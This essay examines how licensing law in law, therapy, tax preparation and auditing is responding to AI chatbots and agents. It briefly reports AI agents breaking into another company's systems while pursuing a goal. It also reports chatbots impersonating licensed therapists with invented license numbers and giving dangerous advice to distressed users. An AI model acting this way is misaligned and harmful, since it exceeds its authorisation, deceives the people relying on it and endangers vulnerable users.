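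3. **Unlicensed practice of law.** Illinois forbids anyone to practice without a license from its Supreme Court, which has defined practice to include preparing court papers and "all advice to clients".

The company wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. The punitive claim is about 33 times the legal costs, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive awards more than nine times the actual damages will seldom be constitutional. Even a complete victory would therefore probably bring in less than $3 million. The order would matter far more to OpenAI, which would have to stop ChatGPT from drafting a complaint or answering the tenant's question about the deposit for anyone in the state.

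In its first public response, OpenAI said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to a spokesperson quoted by Miller (2026) in *Illinois court case against ChatGPT highlights problems with AI offering professional services*. In May it asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT is not a person and uses no "degree of legal knowledge or skill", and that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so. OpenAI also argued that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were any good, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

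Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, criticizes OpenAI for praising ChatGPT as a way to widen access to justice while describing it as a predictor of the next word. The two claims are not strictly contradictory, since a law book is useful without knowing anything. But unlike a law book, ChatGPT can read a letter from someone's attorney and give an opinion on the attorney's motives. It can also pass the bar exam, which makes it hard to take seriously the description of it as having no legal skill.

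The self-representation argument is stronger, but it has a gap. Illinois lets people represent themselves but, as Kalish notes, does not let an unlicensed friend write their briefs. OpenAI therefore needs the court to see ChatGPT as a tool Dela Torre used, like a word processor, rather than as such a friend. Nippon replied that even if ChatGPT is a tool, its maker is responsible for it, as with other products, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* likewise treats the case as a question of product design, which depends on what OpenAI built the system to do, regardless of disclaimers.

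Intent and knowledge are the weakest parts of Nippon's first theory. If a company knows everything its customers type, then OpenAI knew of every contract that anyone has pasted into ChatGPT, and every breach that followed a chat could lead to a lawsuit. Nippon has tried to strengthen its argument by submitting OpenAI's own account of an incident in which its AI agents, which OpenAI described as "hyperfocused" on a goal, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That is evidence that some of OpenAI's models pursue goals, but not that ChatGPT had the goal of getting Dela Torre to break her settlement.

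Nippon also left out what looks like its best statute, a 1917 Illinois law that forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish considers that law the obvious fit. Nippon relied instead on a mid-1800s law written for unlicensed individuals, which strengthens OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person.

The judge had not ruled when Kalish wrote in October 2026. In July the motion to dismiss was on hold while the court considered moving the case to another judge.

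The dispute has so far produced no check on the quality of AI legal advice. In October 2025, before Nippon sued, OpenAI changed its usage terms to forbid people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. The change shifts blame to the user but does not by itself make answers more accurate. *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers, objects that a human lawyer who gives reckless advice faces malpractice suits, court sanctions and disbarment, while AI companies have faced none of these.

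The facts are also an odd fit for licensing law, which exists to protect the client, because here the client's opponent is suing over legal bills. Dela Torre had correct advice from a licensed professional but preferred the chatbot's. A rule requiring a lawyer to approve ChatGPT's legal answers might have stopped the filings, but so could the judge, who can fine people for filing baseless papers and make them ask permission before filing more.

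The judge's power is harder to use if there are many such litigants. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers, and Forrest and Caravello describe the share as essentially zero in 2019. Many of these filings may be valid claims that would not have reached a court without AI. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems, so most of them would probably have no lawyer even if they didn't use a chatbot.

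### Colorado declines to prosecute

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would add restrictions on chatbots, while Colorado has relaxed enforcement. In September 2025 Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which investigates lawyers and unlicensed practice, adopted a policy of giving low priority to cases against developers of legal-help software. According to an ABA Journal report cited in Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*, lawyers must supervise the developers, and the developers must disclose that they are not lawyers. The policy expires after three years. Jessica Yates, who runs the office, said it was meant for people representing themselves, such as tenants in disputes with landlords.

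The policy's supporters have in mind products such as Courtroom5, which uses AI to help people run their own lawsuits and has reportedly served tens of thousands. A research institute at the University of Denver is working with Duke University's law school on a toolkit for other states that want to copy the policy.

A promise not to prosecute is weaker than a change in the law. It binds only the office that made it, which can withdraw it, and it would not stop a private company from suing as Nippon did. The supervising lawyer provides a check on quality only if the lawyer tests the product and can order corrections. Otherwise, the company is just paying to use the lawyer's name. Supervision also brings lawyers some paid work, which makes the policy a mild version of the trade in North Carolina. OpenAI would gain little from the policy, because nobody could meaningfully supervise everything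 ChatGPT tells people about the law.

### Utah and Arizona let outsiders own law firms

Nearly every state bars nonlawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees. The stated reason is that an outside owner might press lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. The rule also prevents a software company from hiring lawyers to vouch for its product and selling their services with it.

Utah's Supreme Court began waiving the rule in August 2020 through a regulatory sandbox, separate from the state AI office that later approved Doctronic. A company can apply to sell legal services with outside owners, with trained staff who are not lawyers, or with software alone. The sandbox's office sorts applicants by risk and requires regular data. It looks for three kinds of harm: customers getting a wrong or unsuitable result, failing to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an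 unnecessary service. The court planned to run the sandbox for two years and later extended it to seven.

Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms, effective January 2021. A firm with outside owners needs a license from the state Supreme Court and must have a compliance lawyer who is responsible for its conduct. Lawyers still give the advice, so the change mainly affected who can profit from legal work. LegalZoom got a license in 2021, which allowed it to employ lawyers in Arizona directly, and the accounting firm KPMG got one in 2025.

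| State | What makes the software or firm lawful | Who checks quality after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1999 | A clear warning to users | Nobody |
| North Carolina, 2016 | Lawyer-reviewed templates, no disclaimers | Customers, by suing |
| Utah, 2020 | The court's approval of the applicant | The sandbox office, from company data |
| Arizona, 2021 | A license for the firm | A compliance lawyer and the court |
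| Colorado, 2025 | Lawyer supervision and disclosure | The supervising lawyer |

Of these, Utah's program comes closest to measuring harm. The office's reports have shown roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services, a low rate, but one that leaves out harm customers never notice. Nobody publishes the same figure for ordinary law firms, so the data cannot show whether using the sandbox is safer than hiring a lawyer. They do rule out the widespread, obvious harm that opponents had predicted.

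The two programs have since diverged. Stanford researchers counted 39 approved companies in Utah and 19 in Arizona in mid-2022. By spring 2025, Utah had about a dozen and Arizona had well over 100, many of them handling personal injury and mass tort claims. Utah's court had tightened admission by asking companies to show that they would reach people whom lawyers were not serving, and it kept the requirement to report harm. Arizona's looser rule attracted investors to work that lawyers already did profitably.

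## State bans on licensed advice from chatbots

While Arizona and Utah were letting new kinds of companies sell legal help, other states were reserving professional work for humans. Nevada and Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, after social workers' associations campaigned for both laws. As statutes, these bans carry none of the antitrust risk of an order from a licensing board. A New York bill would cover medicine, law, psychology, engineering and several other professions, though its sponsors have narrowed it considerably since introducing it.

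### What the three measures forbid

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. A company also may not state or imply that its system can give such care, or call it a therapist, counselor or psychiatrist. "Specifically programmed" covers an app built to run therapy sessions but probably not ChatGPT, which OpenAI built for general use, even if people confide in it. Licensed providers may use AI for scheduling, billing and organizing notes, but not directly with patients, and they must check its summaries for accuracy. Providers who break these rules face discipline from their licensing boards.

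Illinois has a broader ban. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, by AI or any other means, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. Read literally, that could include a meditation app.

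A licensed therapist in Illinois may use AI to keep records and, with the client's written consent, to work from recorded sessions. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". This last prohibition is odd because it seems to rule out software that would warn a therapist when a client's messages suggest suicidal thoughts. The act's list of licensed professionals also leaves out physicians, so these limits apparently don't apply to psychiatrists.

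New York's S7263 began as the broadest of the three. The original version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbade a chatbot's owner to let it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that an unlicensed person would commit a crime by giving. Injured users could sue, and a notice that they were talking to a machine was no defense. Under that version, OpenAI could have faced many more claims like the one in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and unlicensed practice began.

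The sponsors rewrote the bill in May 2026. The New York State Senate's amended text forbids operators to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" of a covered profession. ChatGPT could still tell a tenant to sue her landlord, as long as it did not claim to be a lawyer. Doctors and lawyers could keep using AI in their own work, but a law firm with a chatbot on its website would count as an operator and be liable if the chatbot posed as an attorney.

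| | Nevada AB 406 | Illinois therapy act | New York S7263, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | State health division, by lawsuit | State licensing department, after a hearing | Attorney general, by lawsuit |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 per violation | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per day |
| Right to sue for injured users | None | None | None since the amendment |
| Main professional support | Social workers | Social workers | An AI committee of the state bar, with reservations |
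| Late 2026 | In force since July 2025 | In force since August 2025 | Not enacted |

### Developers and operators in New York

S7263 applies to whoever "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot that talks to users, but not to outside developers that license their technology to them. OpenAI would be liable for ChatGPT. If a startup licensed OpenAI's model and sold it as "Dr. Ana, psychologist", only the startup would be liable, although OpenAI might be the only company able to change how the model behaves. This is nearly the reverse of the American Medical Association's position that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

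Another gap in the bill is that an operator isn't liable if the impersonation results from a user deliberately getting around its terms of service or safeguards. On a platform such as Character.AI, where users create characters for other people to talk to, the operator could forbid doctor characters in its terms and then argue that the character's creator broke them, even though the person who believed the "doctor" did not.

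### Who wanted the bans

The Illinois and Nevada laws were victories for the professions rather than trades with AI developers. The Illinois sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, took up the subject after a group of social workers told him stories of dangerous advice, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025). The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) credits the act to lawmakers, the department and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, and mentions no vendor. Both chambers passed the act unanimously. The association's Nevada chapter says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" in that state.

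New York looks a little more like a trade. In January 2026 the state bar association's AI committee, speaking only for itself, backed S7263 but urged lawmakers to go profession by profession, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake (New York State Bar Association, *Memorandum in Support*, 2026). In April the state's main business lobby opposed the bill and asked the sponsors to target impersonation instead, which they did four weeks later (Business Council of New York State, *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, 2026). The lobby's request may not fully explain the change, since the lead sponsor had already described the bill in March as a ban on impersonation that left general advice alone (Gonzalez, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, 2026).

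The amended bill did not pass. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5 without a floor vote, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). In August, Gonzalez introduced a new version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10675* (2026), which adds teachers to the covered professions. The legislative session ends with the year, so the sponsors will probably have to start over in January.

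### From counselor to self-care

Earkick's chatbot is a cartoon panda that talks with people about their mental health. The company at first avoided calling it a therapist, then adopted the word because users wrote it in reviews and searched for it. After the state bans, Earkick changed "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" on its website (Newsday, 2025). The company kept operating in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the state's law "very muddy".

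The startup Slingshot AI blocked people in Illinois from signing up for Ash, an app it advertised as the first AI designed for therapy, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). In slides on the FDA's website, the company calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app". Leaving Illinois was prudent because the state's act does not define a single violation. If each user counted as one, 1,000 users could lead to penalties of up to $10 million for a company that had raised $93 million.

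Both laws give companies a reason to relabel their apps, because they exempt self-help products that do not "purport to offer" professional care. Frederic Reamer, a social work professor who testifies in licensing cases, doubts that relabeling will work. He told ClearHealthCosts (2026) that Illinois and Nevada would look at whether an app's behavior meets the legal definition of therapy, whatever the company calls it. The main prohibitions fit his reading because they depend on the service provided, but the exemptions depend on what the company claims, which favors Earkick. A regulator has to decide which part controls when an app marketed as self-care conducts something close to a therapy session. Morgan has said that relaxation and calming apps remain legal. An AI "peer coach" for people recovering from addiction would have more trouble, because the Illinois exemption for peer support covers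 only individuals with "lived experience".

New York's amended bill would make the ban much easier to avoid, because an operator could stop its chatbot from claiming a license and leave every other answer unchanged.

### Enforcement so far

Illinois relies on complaints to find violations, according to the Daily Herald. Reports on the two therapy laws, the latest from ClearHealthCosts in August 2026, describe companies withdrawing or rewording their products but mention no fines. That could mean the laws deter companies, or that nobody has tested them.

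The more aggressive cases came from states without such a ban. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 under the state's ordinary medical licensing law. A character called Emilie had told a state investigator posing as a patient that she was a psychiatrist, given an invalid license number and offered to assess whether medication might help. Texas opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta in 2025 under its consumer protection law. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under similar laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). If existing law already covers a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist, S7263 mainly adds a daily fine and an explicit rule that a disclaimer is no defense.

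### The harm behind the bans

Chatbots that pose as therapists are well documented. The Consumer Federation of America complained to regulators in every state that characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had impersonated licensed therapists, invented license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Claiming a false license misleads patients even if the advice is good.

Some chatbots have given terrible advice. The Illinois department cites a news report in which a therapy chatbot recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* describes a study in which a chatbot gave facts about a tall bridge to a distressed user who had just lost a job. A mother has sued Character.AI, alleging that her son died by suicide after an obsessive relationship with one of its companions.

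The first two incidents come from tests with invented users, so they show that chatbots can fail in this way but not how often they do. The lawsuit concerns a companion character, which the therapy laws would probably not cover unless the company had presented it as a source of care.

A therapist who gave such advice could lose a license and face a malpractice suit, but an app's maker has no license to lose. Reamer thinks many of these apps also fall outside the federal health privacy law. These gaps are a good reason to impose duties on the companies. The therapy laws instead remove the products they cover, so they help only if people turn to something better.

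### What people lose

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Newsday that therapists are expensive and scarce nationwide, and that chatbots grounded in science and monitored by humans could help people before they reach a crisis. In late 2025, Wright saw no such product on the market.

The best evidence that a therapy chatbot could work comes from a randomized trial of Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who had not used it. Users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent and their generalized anxiety symptoms by 31 percent. A human monitored every interaction and stepped in when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence, so the trial supports supervised chatbots more than unsupervised ones. Illinois forbids both, so a licensed psychologist there may not let AI conduct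 therapeutic conversations with clients, even while reading every message.

Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot research, wants the field to be more cautious, but complains that Illinois offers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. The FDA told Sedasys's maker how few rescues it would have to show to do without an on-site specialist, but neither therapy law contains a comparable test. Federal approval is an uncertain alternative. The founder of Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot with hundreds of thousands of users, attributed its closure in 2025 largely to the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization.

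Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for both laws through the social workers' association, replies that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that seriously ill people deserve better than a bot offered because of a staff shortage. This is a strong argument for hiring therapists, but a weaker one for banning an app for people who will get no therapist either way.

Critics also suspect protectionism. Illinois's announcement listed "protecting the jobs" of behavioral health providers among the law's benefits, which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, took as proof that the law had two purposes. In Yandle's terms, the social workers were both Baptists and bootleggers. Because therapists are in short supply, an app for people who cannot afford one takes few of their clients. The bigger threat to their income is an insurer or employer that pays for software in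 place of staff. Talkspace, an online therapy company, has told investors that it wants insurance reimbursement for its chatbot, and a health workers' union struck for a day in March over Kaiser Permanente's use of AI to screen patients for mental health care.

### The chatbots people go on using

In a message to Ash's Illinois users, Slingshot complained that the law had banned apps like Ash and left "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is largely right about general-purpose chatbots. Someone who loses access to Ash can open ChatGPT, and neither therapy law requires ChatGPT to respond in any particular way if that person mentions suicide. New York's S7263 would require only that ChatGPT not pose as a professional and that users be clearly told they are talking to an AI.

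Other laws do set such requirements. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect signs of self-harm and direct users to a crisis hotline. Another New York law, signed in October 2026, prohibits about a dozen unsafe features when a companion chatbot talks to a minor, and lets the attorney general seek to shut a chatbot down. California will require a form of system oversight limited to protecting children, under which developers must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit.

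Utah allows therapy chatbots, but they must identify themselves as AI and protect users' data. A company that files a thorough safety policy with the state gets legal protection against claims of unlicensed practice. This gives the company a reason to plan for emergencies, but a filed policy does not prove that the chatbot follows it.

Nevada's ban includes one requirement to test the software, in its section on schools. School counselors may use AI with pupils only under a state education department policy, which must include a method for examining the "accuracy and efficacy" of the AI.

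## Accountants, tax software and the right to sign an audit

The therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada reserve a whole service for license holders, whereas American accounting is only partly reserved. In most states anyone may prepare other people's tax returns for money, but only a certified public accountant (CPA) may sign an audit, the independent check of a company's accounts that investors and lenders rely on. Tax software companies made their main deal with the government, with little involvement from accountants. In auditing, the largest accounting firms build much of their own software, so the auditor and the software vendor are often the same company.

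### The IRS tries to license tax preparers

In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided to set a minimum standard for paid tax preparers. Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2014) writes in *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al* that preparers had to register, pass an exam, and each year pay a fee and complete at least 15 hours of continuing education. The IRS expected the rule to cover 600,000 to 700,000 people. CPAs, lawyers and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) did not have to take the exam.

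Errors by tax preparers were a real problem. For a 2014 study, government investigators posed as taxpayers and visited 19 preparers, only two of whom calculated the correct refund. The sample is too small to give a national error rate, but 17 wrong answers are unlikely to be due to chance.

H&R Block, which runs thousands of tax offices and sells its own software, supported the rule, as did other large firms. The National Consumer Law Center and a group of former IRS commissioners filed briefs on the agency's side. This is close to Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", in which businesses that gain from a rule and groups that favor it on principle both support it. A chain can put all its staff through one course, while a self-employed preparer with 100 clients pays the same fees and gives up about two working days a year. The rule also did not cover do-it-yourself software, because customers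 who use it prepare their own returns. The chains and software makers could have taken on the clients of any small preparer who quit.

Three independent preparers sued the IRS, which had relied on an 1884 law that lets the Treasury regulate "representatives" who practice before it. Congress had passed that law as part of a bill about horses and other property lost in military service. In *Loving v. IRS*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the preparers. Judge Kavanaugh wrote that a representative can act for a client and bind them, but a preparer cannot, and the taxpayer still has to sign the return. Congress had also written specific penalties for preparers, such as those for knowingly understating a client's tax, which would have been pointless if the IRS already had such broad power. As recently as 2009, the IRS stated in its guidance that anyone could prepare a return.

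The court left the question of whether licensing preparers was wise to Congress, which did not act in the decade that followed. Nina Olson, who represented taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, proposed a voluntary credential as "Plan B", according to Taxgirl's *Appellate Court to IRS* (2014). The lawyer for the three preparers did not object. The tax writer Joe Kristan objected that a credential for passing an easier test would hurt enrolled agents, who had passed a harder one. When the IRS went ahead with a voluntary program later that year, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sued to stop it, arguing partly that its members would face more competition, but eventually lost.

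### Free File and Direct File

Software companies had made a separate deal with the IRS long before the licensing rule. In the early 2000s the Bush administration was considering a free government website for filing taxes. In October 2002 the IRS instead signed an agreement with a group of companies called the Free File Alliance. The companies promised free returns to at least 60 percent of taxpayers, later 70 percent, mostly people with lower incomes. In return, the IRS promised not to offer free online tax preparation. Stigler described industries asking the state to keep out their rivals, and in this case the rival was the state. The trade was explicit, but no profession was party to it.

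Few people used what the companies offered. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2020 that about 2.5 million of the 104 million taxpayers eligible in the previous year's filing season, or 2.4 percent, had filed through the program. More than 14 million eligible people had paid for software instead. At $50 each, that would come to $700 million. Some of them may have preferred a paid product, and others filed free through offers outside the program, so the 2.4 percent figure overstates the program's failure. But the companies had made the free version hard to find. In 2019 the news organization ProPublica reported that Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had kept its Free File page out of search results while advertising a different "free" product that charged many of its users.

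The House passed a bill to make the Free File program permanent, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law. In December 2019 the IRS barred companies from hiding their Free File pages and withdrew its promise not to compete with them. H&R Block left the program in 2020 and Intuit in 2021. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all 50 states that it had steered people away from free filing.

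In 2024 the IRS opened its own tax-filing service, Direct File, to people with fairly simple returns in 12 states. About 140,000 people filed with it that year, and nearly 300,000 did in 2025, when 25 states took part. Nine in ten pilot users who answered a survey rated it excellent or above average. The tax software companies said it wasted public money on something the market already supplied. The Trump administration ended it, telling the states in November 2025 that it would not be available in 2026.

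The Treasury estimated that Direct File cost about $138 a return in 2025. That is expensive, but most of the cost of tax software is fixed. With ten times as many users, the same budget would have come to about $14 a return, before any extra spending on customer support.

An AI company needs no license to prepare tax returns in most states. The IRS gives the public some protection by comparing each return with what employers and banks have reported. It will probably notice if a chatbot leaves out a customer's wages, but it probably won't notice a missed deduction, because it has no record of most expenses. The customer then pays too much tax.

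### What the signature on an audit means

An auditor's main product is a short letter giving an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly in every way that matters to investors. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of certainty. In the United States the firm signs in its own name, and a separate public filing names the partner in charge. In the United Kingdom the partner signs personally on the firm's behalf.

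States allow only CPAs in registered firms to issue audit opinions, and generally require CPAs to own a majority of the firm. A software company therefore cannot simply buy an audit firm to acquire its right to sign, the way outside investors can buy law firms in Arizona.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, reviewing a selection of their audits. Accountants from other firms review most audits of private companies. A state board can take away a CPA's license, and federal regulators can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

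Clients and investors can also sue. An auditor whose opinion appears in the documents for a sale of new securities can be liable if the accounts were false. It can avoid liability by showing that, after a reasonable investigation, it had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts were true and "did believe" they were. Congress wrote those words in 1933, when everyone assumed that a person at the firm had formed the belief.

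| | Personal tax return | Audit of a US public company |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do it for pay | Anyone, in most states | A registered firm of CPAs |
| Who signs | The taxpayer, and any paid preparer | The audit firm |
| Who checks afterward | The IRS, for every return | The PCAOB, for a selection of audits |
| Who answers for a mistake | Mainly the taxpayer | The audit firm |

### How much of the testing software now does

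Auditors traditionally test a sample. Suppose a company has 100,000 invoices, 50 of them fake. An auditor who picks 60 at random has about a 3 percent chance of seeing even one of the fakes. Software can check all 100,000. If it flags 1,040 invoices as suspicious, including 40 of the fakes, it has done far better than the sample, but someone still has to work out which of the flagged invoices are fake, and only one in 26 is.

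Firms have used software of this kind on accounting entries and revenue for years. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, examined how the six largest firms approve such tools and found that some of the tools were beginning to include AI. The newest tools are agents, which can plan a test, look up documents and draft a conclusion with little instruction. There seems to be no good measure of how much audit work AI does. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says AI is reaching live audits while much of the market waits to see what happens. Mondaq's *PCAOB releases summary of audit committee chair conversations following transitional year* reports that US audit committee chairs, the directors who oversee a company's auditor, consider the pace of adoption measured.

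Most of the six UK firms prefer to build new tools themselves when nothing suitable exists in their global networks. Smaller firms are more likely to buy from outside vendors. This pattern largely explains why auditing has had no equivalent of the Sedasys fight. A large firm that replaces junior staff with software keeps the savings, at least until clients bargain down the fee, and the rule about who may sign audits keeps out software companies that might otherwise sell them directly. The firm also has no one else to blame for a defect in a tool it wrote.

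### What the regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Audit firms certify their own tools. No regulator approves them before use, whereas the FDA did so for IDx-DR. All six firms in the UK review tested whether tools worked as intended, but some had no written policy for this. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification documents, while others left that to training and guidance. When a tool came from their global network, some UK firms tested it again and others did not.

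The FRC published the review in June 2025 with its first guidance on AI. FRC (2025) said in the announcement that AI tools were "moving beyond experimentation" in some audits. The guidance requires the audit file to document any AI tool used, and the FRC expects firms to design these tools to be appropriately explainable. The review also found that the firms had not been formally tracking how the tools affected audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025), though the FRC noted that they were working on ways to do so.

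In March 2026 the FRC went further and issued guidance on generative and agentic AI. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance was not a response to bad audits. *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026) explains that the human auditor keeps ultimate responsibility under UK standards.

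The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is unusually specific about how an AI agent can go wrong. For example, the agent may invent or leave out information, or lose track of its goal as it repeatedly condenses its instructions to save space. Small errors can also grow as one component passes its work to the next. When an agent stops for a human decision, the auditor may not understand the task, may lack technical knowledge or may show automation bias.

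American regulators have moved more slowly. In November 2025 a PCAOB member, Christina Ho, said the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear principles for responsible use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). A month later the acting chair, George Botic, said AI had improved risk assessment and freed auditors for work that requires judgment, but warned against relying on it too much. According to the law firm King & Spalding, he also said early results from the 2025 inspections of the largest firms showed fewer deficient audits. AI may have contributed, but inspectors would have to compare audits done with and without it to know.

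The administration gave the PCAOB new leadership in February 2026, and the board asked the public what it should work on. AI and private equity's purchases of accounting firms were near the top of the issues raised in dozens of replies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). In June the board listed AI as a possible project in its first request for comment on which standards to write (Soyoung Ho, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, 2026). The chair, Jim Logothetis, has said that AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

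By November the board had a research project on technology and a plan for staff guidance, but no AI standard. Staff guidance helps auditors apply existing standards and is weaker than a new standard would be. The PCAOB's agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, now uses "super intelligence" where the June request used "artificial intelligence", apparently for the same tools.

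### What the accountants and the state boards ask for

The AICPA writes the standards for audits of private companies, so it can set many of its own terms without asking a legislature. Its October 2026 guide covers both clients' use of AI in their accounts and auditors' use of it in testing (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Under the guide, auditors should find out early how far a client relies on AI, and firms should strengthen their controls and supervision. The institute's standards board is also considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

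Outside vendors have little part in this. Christina Ho, who left the PCAOB and now works for a company called Oath Verified, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology companies as standards change (Cohn 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). She now has a commercial reason to say so, but she had also pressed the PCAOB on technology while she was a regulator there.

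The AICPA and the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) were among eight organizations of accountants, architects, engineers and landscape architects that founded the Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing (ARPL) in 2019. Associations Now's *Associations Launch Coalition to Support Professional Licensing* reports that they feared broad bills against licensing, after legislative battles in Louisiana and Missouri the year before. The alliance was not a response to AI. It argues that its members' professions differ from floristry and nail care because a bad audit or bridge harms people who never hired the professional. This argument is strong for bridges and pension funds.

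ARPL's *The Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing* (2026) describes a coalition of professional associations and their licensing boards that represents 1.35 million professionals. The coalition includes no automation vendors, so it is joint sponsorship among professions, not a bargain with AI developers. It puts regulators and the people they regulate on the same side of a lobbying campaign. North Carolina's dental board got into legal trouble for acting too much like a trade association, but boards can still support a trade association that lobbies.

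The alliance has since turned to AI. It surveyed 1,200 US voters, and NASBA's *Regulation and Oversight Matter* gives the results:

- 69 percent believed that AI could increase public safety risks without rigorous licensing and expert human oversight.
- 76 percent thought state licensing boards were best equipped to ensure responsible use of AI in their industries.
- 64 percent opposed lowering licensing standards to relieve staff shortages.

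The alliance ran the survey, and its members benefit if legislators believe the results. The sampling error for 1,200 people is only about three points, so the wording is the bigger worry. The first statement combines licensing with human oversight, so someone who wants a human to check AI but does not care about licenses would still agree with it. An earlier alliance survey of 952 likely voters in 2019, before ChatGPT, found that 75 percent thought licensing important for ensuring qualifications (ARPL's *Consumers Care About Professional Licensing* (2020)). The newer survey found the same percentage on a similar question, so AI does not seem to have changed the public's general opinion of licenses.

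The alliance wants to use the AI results to gain a part in writing the rules. GL Solutions' *Survey* quotes the alliance's conclusion that boards are "well-positioned to support lawmakers in creating responsible AI policy". In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), the legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth argues that licensing boards adapt slowly to technology and so limit the public's access to useful services. Both may be right, since a board can know the work well and still be reluctant to let software do it.

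*Responsible Professional Licensing Protects the Public* (2025), a toolkit from NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, says states must maintain licensing standards despite workforce shortages. Yet in 2025 NASBA and the AICPA backed a new route to the CPA license that replaces a fifth year of college with a second year of work experience, partly because too few people were entering the profession. They can reasonably say that a year of work teaches as much as a year of classes, but they are more flexible about entry requirements than about who may sign an audit.

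The alliance also argues that its members should be licensed because they "bear legal responsibility" for their work. The American Medical Association argues almost the reverse, that physicians should keep control of AI but be protected from lawsuits over its errors. The accountants' version is easier to defend, because the person with the exclusive right to sign an audit is also liable if it is wrong.

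### Does the signer still understand the work?

India has a plainer version of the same rule. Software there already does much of the routine bookkeeping, such as reading invoices and matching bank records, but only a human chartered accountant can certify a company's accounts. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rule to the severe liability for a wrong certification, and says the law requires a human however good the software becomes.

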